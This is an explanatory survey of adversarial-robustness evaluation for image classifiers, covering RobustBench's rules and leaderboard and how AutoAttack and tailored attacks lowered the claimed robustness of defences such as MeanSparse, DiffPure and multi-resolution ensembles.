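RobustBench requires a model's gradients to be generally non-zero. Rounding the input, for example, makes them zero, so an attacker needs either a gradient-free method, which is usually weaker, or BPDA with a stand-in chosen for that defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defence based only on zero gradients, so they did not expect to lose much by excluding such defences.

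A model must also be deterministic, giving the same output whenever it receives the same picture. EoT often defeats a randomised defence, but not always. Randomness also makes "correct under every allowed change" ambiguous, because a model may classify the same altered picture correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can be useful, since some methods rely on it to prove robustness.

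Finally, a model must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. Defense-GAN breaks this rule because it searches for the picture nearest to the input that its generator can make. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or requires a great deal of computation, and an attack usually has to account for the quantity the search minimises.

RobustBench accepts defences with provable guarantees if they meet the three conditions. One CIFAR-10 entry has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The trade-off is a standard accuracy of only 44.73%.

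Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the field by discouraging research on the kinds of defence they exclude. They say that reliable evaluation is not feasible without these restrictions, but that they are working to relax them. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher who wants a place in a well-known ranking has a reason to avoid randomised models, even if a good one might exist. The rules select for defences that a standard attack can measure, which are not necessarily the best ones. They also let in some defences that mislead attacks. The defence by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, has non-zero gradients and was admitted, although those gradients are a poor guide for an attack.

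### From submission to score

A new entry must have a public paper, which can be a preprint, and a checkpoint, the file that holds the model's trained weights. Croce and colleagues provide a function that runs AutoAttack and writes the results to a small file. Submitters fill in the rest, including whether they used extra training data and the robust accuracy their paper reported. For example, the file for a 2020 model by Rice and colleagues lists a robust accuracy of 58% as reported and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Submitters then open a public request on GitHub using a standard form.

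These figures are the submitters' claims, so the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves to check that they can reproduce them. The repository's automatic tests don't check this because they compare only ordinary accuracy with the recorded value.

A log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, records one such run on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model by Peng and colleagues. After more than ten hours, when the two APGD attacks and FAB had finished, the model still classified 71.07% of the pictures correctly. The batch sizes in the log show that 7,108 pictures had reached FAB, which fooled the model on one of them. The leaderboard lists the same 71.07%, so Square Attack did not fool the model on any of the remaining pictures.

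If submitters provide no checkpoint, RobustBench may list the model temporarily based on their own AutoAttack result. It labels the entry "unverified", and the maintainers reserve the right to remove it. Submitters can also email the maintainers a checkpoint privately. The maintainers can then verify the result, but nobody else can download the model from RobustBench and try a better attack.

The Model Zoo, RobustBench's collection of downloadable models, held 76 of the 99 models on the main CIFAR-10 board in spring 2026. A user can load one with two lines of code. Croce and colleagues also wanted the collection to improve how attacks are tested. The public CIFAR-10 challenge used a single model, on which the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points. With dozens of models, researchers can show whether a new attack works more widely.

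### Two score columns and a warning

Each entry on the adversarial boards has an AutoAttack score and a best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation the maintainers have accepted. The boards rank entries by best known robust accuracy. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on an entry, including the defence's designers, can submit the result. Accepting a designer's figure is safe because it can only lower the score.

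On the main board, as RobustBench showed it in April 2026, the AutoAttack and best known columns differed for 16 of the 99 models. In 11 of these cases, the designers had run a further targeted attack themselves, and the difference was at most 0.13 points. In the other five, it ranged from 0.37 to 11.10 points. For the remaining 83 models, the best known figure is the AutoAttack score, and the column does not show whether anyone has looked for a better attack.

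The leaderboard also has small gaps. An early version of RobustBench's home page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed the 52.81% robust accuracy that Qin and colleagues reported for their own model. The April 2026 board has AutoAttack's 52.84% in both columns, so the best known value is too high by 0.03 percentage points, or three test images.

Another column marks AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable. The mark is based mainly on a warning that AutoAttack's code prints when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 of 10,000 images) beyond the white-box attacks. The code has automatically checked for unsuitable or insufficient tests since September 2021, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

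The warning is meant to prompt someone to design an adaptive attack, but it does not change the score. In April 2026, two models on the main board had the warning, and they also had the two largest gaps between the columns.

| Defence | Warning | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest signals only (Xiao and colleagues) | yes | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE | yes | 71.28% | 64.20% |
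| MeanSparse, first model | no | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, second model | no | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS | no | 70.08% | 69.71% |

The check therefore caught the worst cases and missed three smaller ones. This fits its design, since it works only if Square Attack succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and a defence that hinders both can pass. The record may also make the check look more reliable than it is, because a warning attracts attackers, and an unflagged model with an equally poor score may have attracted none.

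Another 32 models, about a third of the board, are marked "Unknown" in the warning column. All of them come from papers that first appeared in 2020 or earlier, before the automatic checks existed. "Unknown" means only that the board has no result for the reliability check, unlike "unverified", which refers to a missing checkpoint.

### A larger place for adaptive attacks

The October 2020 paper covered 34 ℓ∞ models and six ℓ2 models, all for CIFAR-10. It accepted adaptive evaluations but predicted that they would matter only in exceptional cases. The home page at the time made the stronger claim that robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks for models that met the entry rules.

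The board gave little reason to doubt this in late 2020. It had a single column for robust accuracy, and five rows had a note that the designers' own evaluation had been slightly stronger than AutoAttack. The largest of these corrections was 0.06 points. The model by Xiao and colleagues was listed at 18.50%, with no sign that the figure was doubtful.

Croce and colleagues presented the project at an ICLR workshop in 2021 and published a longer version at NeurIPS that year. By then Edoardo Debenedetti of EPFL had joined them, the board had more than 120 evaluations, and the Model Zoo had more than 80 models. In the new abstract, they name a danger that the first version's abstract had not mentioned, "overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack". Once every designer tests against the same four attacks, some defences will do well because they happen to resist those four. They therefore ask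 for adaptive evaluations, especially of models that trigger the warning, and say they may loosen the entry rules later.

The home page's claim that one can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks now has one added word, "mostly", before "without". The addition was needed, because the largest correction on the main board had grown from 0.06 to 11.10 points by April 2026.

### What the collected models showed

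Having many models in one format let Croce and colleagues look for patterns across them. Robustness claims were less inflated for the ℓ2 budget than for the ℓ∞ budget. Among 13 CIFAR-10 models, the ℓ2 overestimates were small and no defence fell to zero accuracy. The most robust of the 13 was 82.32% accurate under attack, and its ordinary accuracy was higher than the undefended model's, at 95.74% against 94.78%. That last comparison favours the robust model because it was a larger network trained with extra data.

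Models that ranked high in robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set generally also ranked high on similar images from other collections, so the scores do not merely reflect a fit to the original 10,000 images.

Croce and colleagues then checked the models' calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. They sorted each model's answers into 15 groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

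$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|,
$$

where *n_b* of the *n* pictures fall into group *b*. If a model is on average 60% confident about a tenth of the pictures and gets 80% of those right, the group adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

Most robust models were less well calibrated than the undefended one and, unusually, were underconfident. The exceptions were two defences that enlarge the margin between classes instead of training within a fixed budget, which were overconfident like the undefended model. Only one ℓ2 model had a lower calibration error than the undefended model, 1.41% against 3.71%.

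Dividing all of a model's logits by a well-chosen constant corrects much of this without changing any answer. After this rescaling, the undefended model's error fell to 1.11%, and again only one ℓ2 model did better, with 1.00%. Someone who uses a robust model's confidence to decide when to consult a person should therefore adjust that confidence first.

A model with good average robustness may still be much less robust on some classes than on others. To compare models, Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the accuracies on the ten classes by their mean. This ratio fell as average robust accuracy rose, and they conclude that the disparity shrinks as models improve.

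The ratio can fall even if the gap between classes stays the same. If two classes have robust accuracies of 30% and 50%, the ratio is 10/40, or 25%. If both gain 30 points, the ratio drops to 10/70, or about 14%, although the weaker class is still 20 points behind.

The class comparison used a much shorter attack, APGD with targeted DLR against three classes, with 20 iterations each. This takes about 120 passes through the network per picture, compared with 9,700 for a picture that withstands all of AutoAttack. The results were on average within half a point of those from the full evaluation.

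### Upkeep since 2021

RobustBench kept growing for some years. In May 2022 the maintainers added a more realistic set of ImageNet corruptions that accounts for how far away objects are. They also removed an unnecessary resizing step from the older ImageNet corruption test, and this swapped the top two entries.

Activity has since slowed. In April 2026, the newest papers on the main board were from 2024. As of August 2025, the CIFAR-10 corruptions board had no entries later than 2022, and in May 2026 the latest news on the project's package page was still the two items from May 2022. As of late August 2025, the last recorded change to RobustBench's code was from about March that year. Ecosyste.ms lists 22 open issues for the AutoAttack code and dates its last change to May 2024.

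The project was still active, with ten code uploads and seven pull-request events in a year and about 2,000 package downloads in a month, according to the same index. Requests took two months on average to close. RobustBench also installs a fixed revision of AutoAttack, so a lack of changes to AutoAttack does little harm and helps keep old and new scores consistent.

The leaderboard depends largely on designers to submit new defences, so it can miss some. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an ImageNet model whose ℓ∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 11.4 points above the previous record. That model is missing from the Model Zoo, where the best ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of 59.68%.

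## 2020 to 2025: high standard scores that tailored attacks brought down

In February 2020, a month before AutoAttack appeared, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no fixed set of attacks can replace adaptive ones. They broke all thirteen defences they took from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, using attacks designed by hand. Over the next five years, several defences that scored well under AutoAttack lost much of their robust accuracy, or all of their advantage, to attacks designed for them.

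### Thirteen defences and the case for a common baseline

Almost all of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These tests still missed weaknesses, often because designers reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, which showed only the attack that finally worked, so they also describe their own failed attempts.

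One of the thirteen, "The Odds are Odd", is a detector that adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the class scores shift too much. It detects both the abnormally confident adversarial examples that PGD tends to produce and the ones abnormally close to the decision boundary that minimum-norm attacks produce. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that picture's. "The Odds are Odd" had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these examples, and a version with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise (EoT), the detection rate fell to zero. The original evaluation had also used EoT, but with the ordinary PGD loss, which still produced overconfident examples.

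None of the thirteen attacks, including this one, needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as they could to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and added complications only when that failed. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", a claim that researchers have since tested with language-model agents.

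The sample favours that conclusion because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. A single method is unlikely to break every defence in such a sample, even if it would break most published defences. Without tuning, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of two of the thirteen, both by Pang and colleagues, to almost zero. It would not work against "The Odds are Odd", because it searches for inputs that the model misclassifies without accounting for the detector.

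In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues argue for a common baseline because adaptive attacks take time and each has to fit a single defence. A leaderboard that waited for them would have gaps, as RobustML did. They preferred a reliable test of some defences to an open leaderboard on which many scores might be far too high. Using a common baseline is compatible with using adaptive attacks. A standard attack that succeeds refutes a robustness claim with little effort, but when it fails, somebody still has to try an attack designed for that defence. It was not yet clear how often this second step would change the score.

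### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues' defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer. In the setting that Tramèr and colleagues tested, a layer of 1,000 values passes on only 100, and a tiny change to the picture changes which ones. Xiao and colleagues intended the resulting jumps in the output to make gradients useless to an attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted how the model's scores change near a picture and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only the flat stretch on which it is computed, so they averaged the local slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture and repeated this for 100 steps. This takes two million passes through the model per picture, about 200 times as many as AutoAttack needs for a picture that withstands it. The attack reduced the accuracy of an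 adversarially trained model with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone leaves accuracy far higher, so adding the defence had made the model less robust.

RobustBench lists a different network with the same defence. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts and APGD once more, which reduced it to 7.40%. Repeating a standard attack helped because each run can end at a different point on such a jagged surface. They add that AutoAttack had not failed completely, since it had already removed about 34 of the 45 points between the reported figure and 7.40%. The true figure may be lower still, because averaging brought the related model down to 0.16%.

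RobustBench's reliability flag marks this entry, but that is weak evidence that the flag works, because Croce and colleagues designed it after seeing Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks on this same model.

### The stable neural ODE

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, 2021) added a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) near the end of a classifier. A neural ODE starts from the features the classifier has computed and follows a learned flow for a fixed time. Kang designed the flow to have stable resting points. A picture and its slightly altered copy should start close together and come to rest at the same place.

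The defence appeared to raise the accuracy of a TRADES-trained CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%. The evaluation included a transfer test, which ran the defended model on the pictures AutoAttack had returned for the undefended one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this test was flawed, because AutoAttack's code returns the original picture when the attack fails or the model had already misclassified it. Without the defence, the TRADES model withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of their 1,000 test pictures, so more than half of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered.

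Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran APGD on the TRADES model and kept every altered image, including those that had not fooled it. The defended model's accuracy on these images was 52.2%, slightly lower than without the defence, compared with 60.9% when they transferred AutoAttack's output.

The gradients were also part of the problem. Kang had computed them with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) differentiated directly through the solver's steps, and with those gradients AutoAttack itself lowered accuracy to 49.28%.

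The RobustBench entry applies the same defence to a stronger model. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%, and adding APGD examples transferred from the undefended model lowered this to 64.20%. The flag marked this entry, which is better evidence that the flag works than the k-winners-take-all case, because nobody had designed the flag around this model.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify a model after its adversarial training has finished. They run the training pictures through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of values that one filter produces. Before every activation function they then insert the operator

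$$
a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

If μ is 0.50 and ασ is 0.05, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.50, while 0.58 passes unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. With this change, the top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record.

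Inside the blocked range, the operator's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues insert the operator after training because the network could not learn through it. The zero gradient also obstructs gradient-based attacks. APGD with BPDA got around this and lowered the record to 73.10%, and the unmodified model returned to first place.

The next table compares each defended model with the model it was built on. The figures come from RobustBench, with the CIFAR-100 figures taken from its separate leaderboard for that dataset.

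| Defence | Model without it, best known | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | yes |
| MeanSparse, record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | no |
| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | no |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | no |

All four defences appeared to add between 1 and 5 points under AutoAttack, but tailored attacks brought all four models below their starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because the defended models faced an extra attack, which may fully explain the gaps of 0.4 or 0.6 points. Even so, the claimed gains disappeared in every case.

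MeanSparse did not trigger the flag on any of the three models, probably because the operator weakens gradients without destroying them. APGD still worked well enough that Square Attack, which is usually much weaker on colour images, found few further adversarial examples. For the same reason, MeanSparse meets the entry rule that gradients must be generally non-zero.

### Nine defences that adapt at test time

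RobustBench does not admit models that solve an optimisation problem while they classify. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine such defences. Some "purify" the picture before classifying it, and others adjust the model to each picture. The results in the table are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except those for Chen and colleagues, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | What it does to each picture | Slowdown | Reported | Re-test | Model without it |
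|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | follows a stable flow | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | corrects the values in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | raises the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | raises confidence in the model's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | makes two views of the picture agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
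| Qian and colleagues | purifies with a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | lowers a detector's suspicion | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues | restores structure typical of natural pictures | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues | adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues had reported 50%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had to train their own copy, which reached only 34.5% under the original test, so they used that figure as the starting point.

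Every defence was less robust than claimed. Four weakened a model that was already robust, and one made no difference. The other four improved weak models, but only Yoon and colleagues' defence did so by a large margin. It reached 33.7% and made the classifier 176 times slower, while ordinary adversarial training scores higher without that slowdown.

Alfarra and colleagues' defence could not have made the model more robust, because it raises the model's confidence in the answer already given and, apart from rounding errors, never changes that answer. It only flattens the loss that attacks try to increase. Alfarra and colleagues had noted that adversarial examples from the undefended model get around the defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested it with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class and not the confidence, and accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.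 APGD examples made on the undefended model reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

In Mao and colleagues' transfer tests, AutoAttack left 67.79% accuracy, while a simpler attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss left 63.83%, a sign that the AutoAttack result was unreliable. The likely cause is the default that had also misled Kang, which made AutoAttack return most of the pictures unchanged. Croce, Gowal and colleagues suspect that the same default misled Wu and colleagues.

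The best attack differed from defence to defence, as Tramèr and colleagues would have predicted. But eight of the nine were versions of APGD, combined with transfer, BPDA or EoT as needed, so the manual work had shrunk to choosing and combining standard methods. Only the ninth, RayS, came from outside this set.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. In 2022 Nie and colleagues used one as a defence, called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming picture *x* with random noise *n*,

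$$
x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n,
$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown the attacker's small change, and the model should restore a natural picture. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which was then far above most adversarially trained models.

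Attacking the whole defence requires the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing all those steps can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids the storage. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a *surrogate process* that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the attacker can differentiate it directly. The attacker then uses the resulting gradients against the full defence. The table shows Lee and Kim's results for DiffPure, for GDMP (a variant that steers the denoising towards the input) and for ADP, the defence by Yoon and colleagues.

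| Defence | BPDA | PGD with EoT, adjoint gradients | AutoAttack, direct gradients | PGD with EoT, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | – | – | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | – | 59.53% | 33.48% |

Better gradients alone lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. With the same gradients, PGD with EoT, which averaged over 20 random purifications per step, lowered it by nearly 17 points more than AutoAttack did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EoT for this kind of defence. Their figure for ADP is close to the 33.7% that Croce, Gowal and colleagues had found using a different method.

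BPDA did worst, although many designers had treated it as the strongest available attack. In its usual form, it assumes that purification barely changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers and found that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion models change even clean pictures considerably.

Much of DiffPure's remaining strength seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random choices in advance and concluded that these defences mostly evade the attack direction and do little to remove the perturbation. *DiffAttack* (2023) found purifiers with few diffusion steps easier to break, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, judged existing evaluations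 of DiffPure insufficient and used attacks with full gradients, many iterations and many EoT samples.

To get full gradients without the memory cost, later attackers used *checkpointing*. The program stores only the picture after each denoising step and recomputes the rest when it works backwards. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the available code and found five problems:

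- Attackers averaged too few purifications, often because the code ran them one at a time, so the gradients were noisy.
- A widely used library rounded the time steps, and the backward pass could then call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
- The backward pass did not always reuse the same random noise. This matters little for DiffPure but can distort the gradients of guided methods.
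- Guided purifiers consult the input again during denoising, and the code ignored this second route from the input to the answer. Following it requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default.
- The code for DiffHammer, another recent attack, applied Lee and Kim's surrogate process incorrectly.

The fourth problem affected the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The attack's gradients left out the path through the guidance, so they carried almost no information, and the MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. Against an attack with correct gradients, the model classified 25.78% of images correctly by majority vote over 128 purifications of each image.

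Kassis and colleagues also counted the attack's successes differently. Earlier studies usually purified the final adversarial example once. If a picture has a 10% chance of being misread on each purification, a single test will usually count it as correctly classified. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error, while a majority vote over ten purifications will almost never be wrong. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under both counts, for 256 pictures and a budget of 8/255.

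| Defence | Any error in 10, earlier code | Any error in 10, corrected gradients | Majority of 10, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The first two columns show the effect of the corrections, although the earlier run used PGD and the later one used AutoAttack. Part of the remaining gap to older figures comes from how the results are counted. When Kassis and colleagues purified each DiffPure example once, accuracy was 48.05%, slightly higher than Lee and Kim's 46.84%. So the claim that purification "collapses" depends on whether the attacker can resubmit an image, which is easier against a spam filter than against a login system that locks after a few attempts.

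With corrected gradients, a standard attack was about as strong as attacks built for purifiers. On DiffPure, scored by majority vote, AutoAttack left 39.45% of pictures correctly classified and DiffHammer left 38.28%, a difference of three pictures. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all purifications pulls the attack in conflicting directions, so it should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that accurate gradients make this unnecessary, and on GDMP their standard attack was clearly stronger. On the any-error count for DiffPure, however, DiffHammer left 10.16% against AutoAttack's 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but 18 pictures out of 256 is a large gap to explain that way.

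Kassis and colleagues' most damaging attack falls outside the usual threat model. It makes smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels and limits them by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, with no cap on any single pixel. DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This shows that purification fails against changes people would hardly notice, but the figure is not comparable with scores for a per-pixel limit of 8/255. *TARO* (2026) confirms that a version of DiffPure falls to 0.0% under this attack and reports that its own new purifier remains substantially more robust. Its test averaged 20 purifications in the attack, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so a stronger test might narrow the difference.

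### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. Its defence gives the classifier four copies of each image at once, with sides of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all scaled back to full size with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also makes predictions from many layers of the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.

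A step called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes, say, the second-highest score for each class, so that one extreme layer can't decide the result. Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and an attacker has fooled only the third. The plain averages are 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so "dog" wins. After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The second-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

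Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a further reason for confidence. When they optimised an image to raise its score for a class, the changes looked to people like that class. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples people can interpret will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model from the released code and attacked it on 100 images per dataset, repeating each test ten times. They found that the random transformations make the loss spiky and that CrossMax masks the gradient. So they created their adversarial examples on a copy of the model that averages its layers' predictions, then tested them on the original model. The table shows the effect of each change to the attack.

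| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| with examples from the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| with more steps, more EoT samples and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD was already stronger than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps smoothed out some of the randomness. Replacing CrossMax, which required understanding how the defence works, caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. The rest of the attack came from earlier papers. Zhang and colleagues, who include Croce and Hein, conclude that AutoAttack is not enough for a defence like this, and that breaking new defences now mainly requires applying known techniques thoroughly.

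The first version of their paper wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort could not reproduce the result with his own code. He found that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and that each round measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The changes grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Zhang confirmed the error in December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly. The corrected paper thanks Fort and recommends saving the adversarial examples to disk so that a separate program can check them against the original pictures.

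Fort (2025) also defended the method in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. His own adaptive attack, with the budget enforced, left a larger version of the model with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is less than half of the 48% first claimed. He showed an audience two of the altered pictures and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the model. He argues that the model has not really failed if a change makes a house look like a road to people too. This is fair in principle, since a threat model assumes that the right answer stays the same. But two pictures and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found many successful changes with no visible meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger, unreleased models behind the highest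 scores, so their 11% and 14% apply only to the public version.

### Overfitting to AutoAttack, or escaping it

A defence can score too well on AutoAttack because its designers overfit to it, choosing features because they raise the score, or because something in the defence disrupts gradient attacks in general. Most of the cases above seem to fit the second explanation. Xiao and colleagues published k-winners-take-all before AutoAttack existed, so they could not have tuned it to AutoAttack. The solver in the stable neural ODE and the long denoising chain in DiffPure would have hampered any attack that relied on the adjoint method, and poor gradients also weakened PGD on DiffPure.

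MeanSparse is the best candidate for overfitting. Amini and colleagues chose the width of the blocked range that gave the highest robustness against APGD and AutoAttack without hurting ordinary accuracy. This search can select a setting that hides gradients from APGD as readily as one that removes adversarial examples. The same selection can happen unintentionally across a field if researchers drop the ideas that AutoAttack breaks and publish the rest.

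There is little sign that ordinary adversarial training has benefited in this way. Some designers ran a further targeted attack on their own RobustBench entries, and it barely lowered the scores. But that attack also follows gradients, so it could miss the same weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

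## 2021 to 2026: rival ensembles and tests of the attacks themselves

Designers tested eleven of their own adversarially trained models on the main RobustBench board with a further targeted attack, MultiTargeted, which restarts repeatedly and aims at a different wrong class each time. It lowered the scores by a median of 0.04 points, or four pictures out of 10,000, and never by more than 0.13. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, a newer attack called MALT lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to miss very little that other gradient attacks can find on ordinary adversarially trained models.

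From late 2020, several groups nevertheless tried to improve on its fixed, hand-picked set of attacks. They let a search or a simple rule choose the attacks, hoping for lower scores, less computation or both.

### Searching for attacks

AutoAttack's four attacks run independently. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran attacks in a chain, each starting from the altered picture the previous one produced. A projection between attacks keeps the total change within the budget. The first attack should bring the picture close to the decision boundary, where the next is more likely to succeed.

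Each position in a chain can hold one of six ℓ∞ attacks or none, with eight possible budgets and eight possible numbers of steps, so there are about 90 million chains of length three. Mao and colleagues searched for a good chain with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best chains found so far, and favoured chains that broke more pictures with fewer gradient computations. The search took three days on one graphics processor. The winning chain ran MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and then an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss for 125.

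On four CIFAR-10 models with conventional adversarial training, this chain lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.10 points more than AutoAttack did. Mao and colleagues counted 800 gradient computations per image for the chain and 4,850 for AutoAttack. The difference in accuracy was larger on two ImageNet models, at 1.7 and 2.1 points, measured on 1,000 images. Repeating the search for each defence lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by only about another 0.1 points.

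Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, took on a harder problem. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues observed that most adaptive attacks recombine familiar parts, and they automated the recombining. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, works in three stages:

1. It tries to make the network easier to attack, by removing layers or applying BPDA to them. It keeps the version on which APGD does best.
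2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 pictures and keeps the best quarter. It then doubles the number of pictures and repeats the selection until one combination remains.
3. It sets aside the pictures that this attack breaks and searches for a second and a third attack on the rest.

The tool makes its adversarial examples on the altered network but counts them only if they fool the original.

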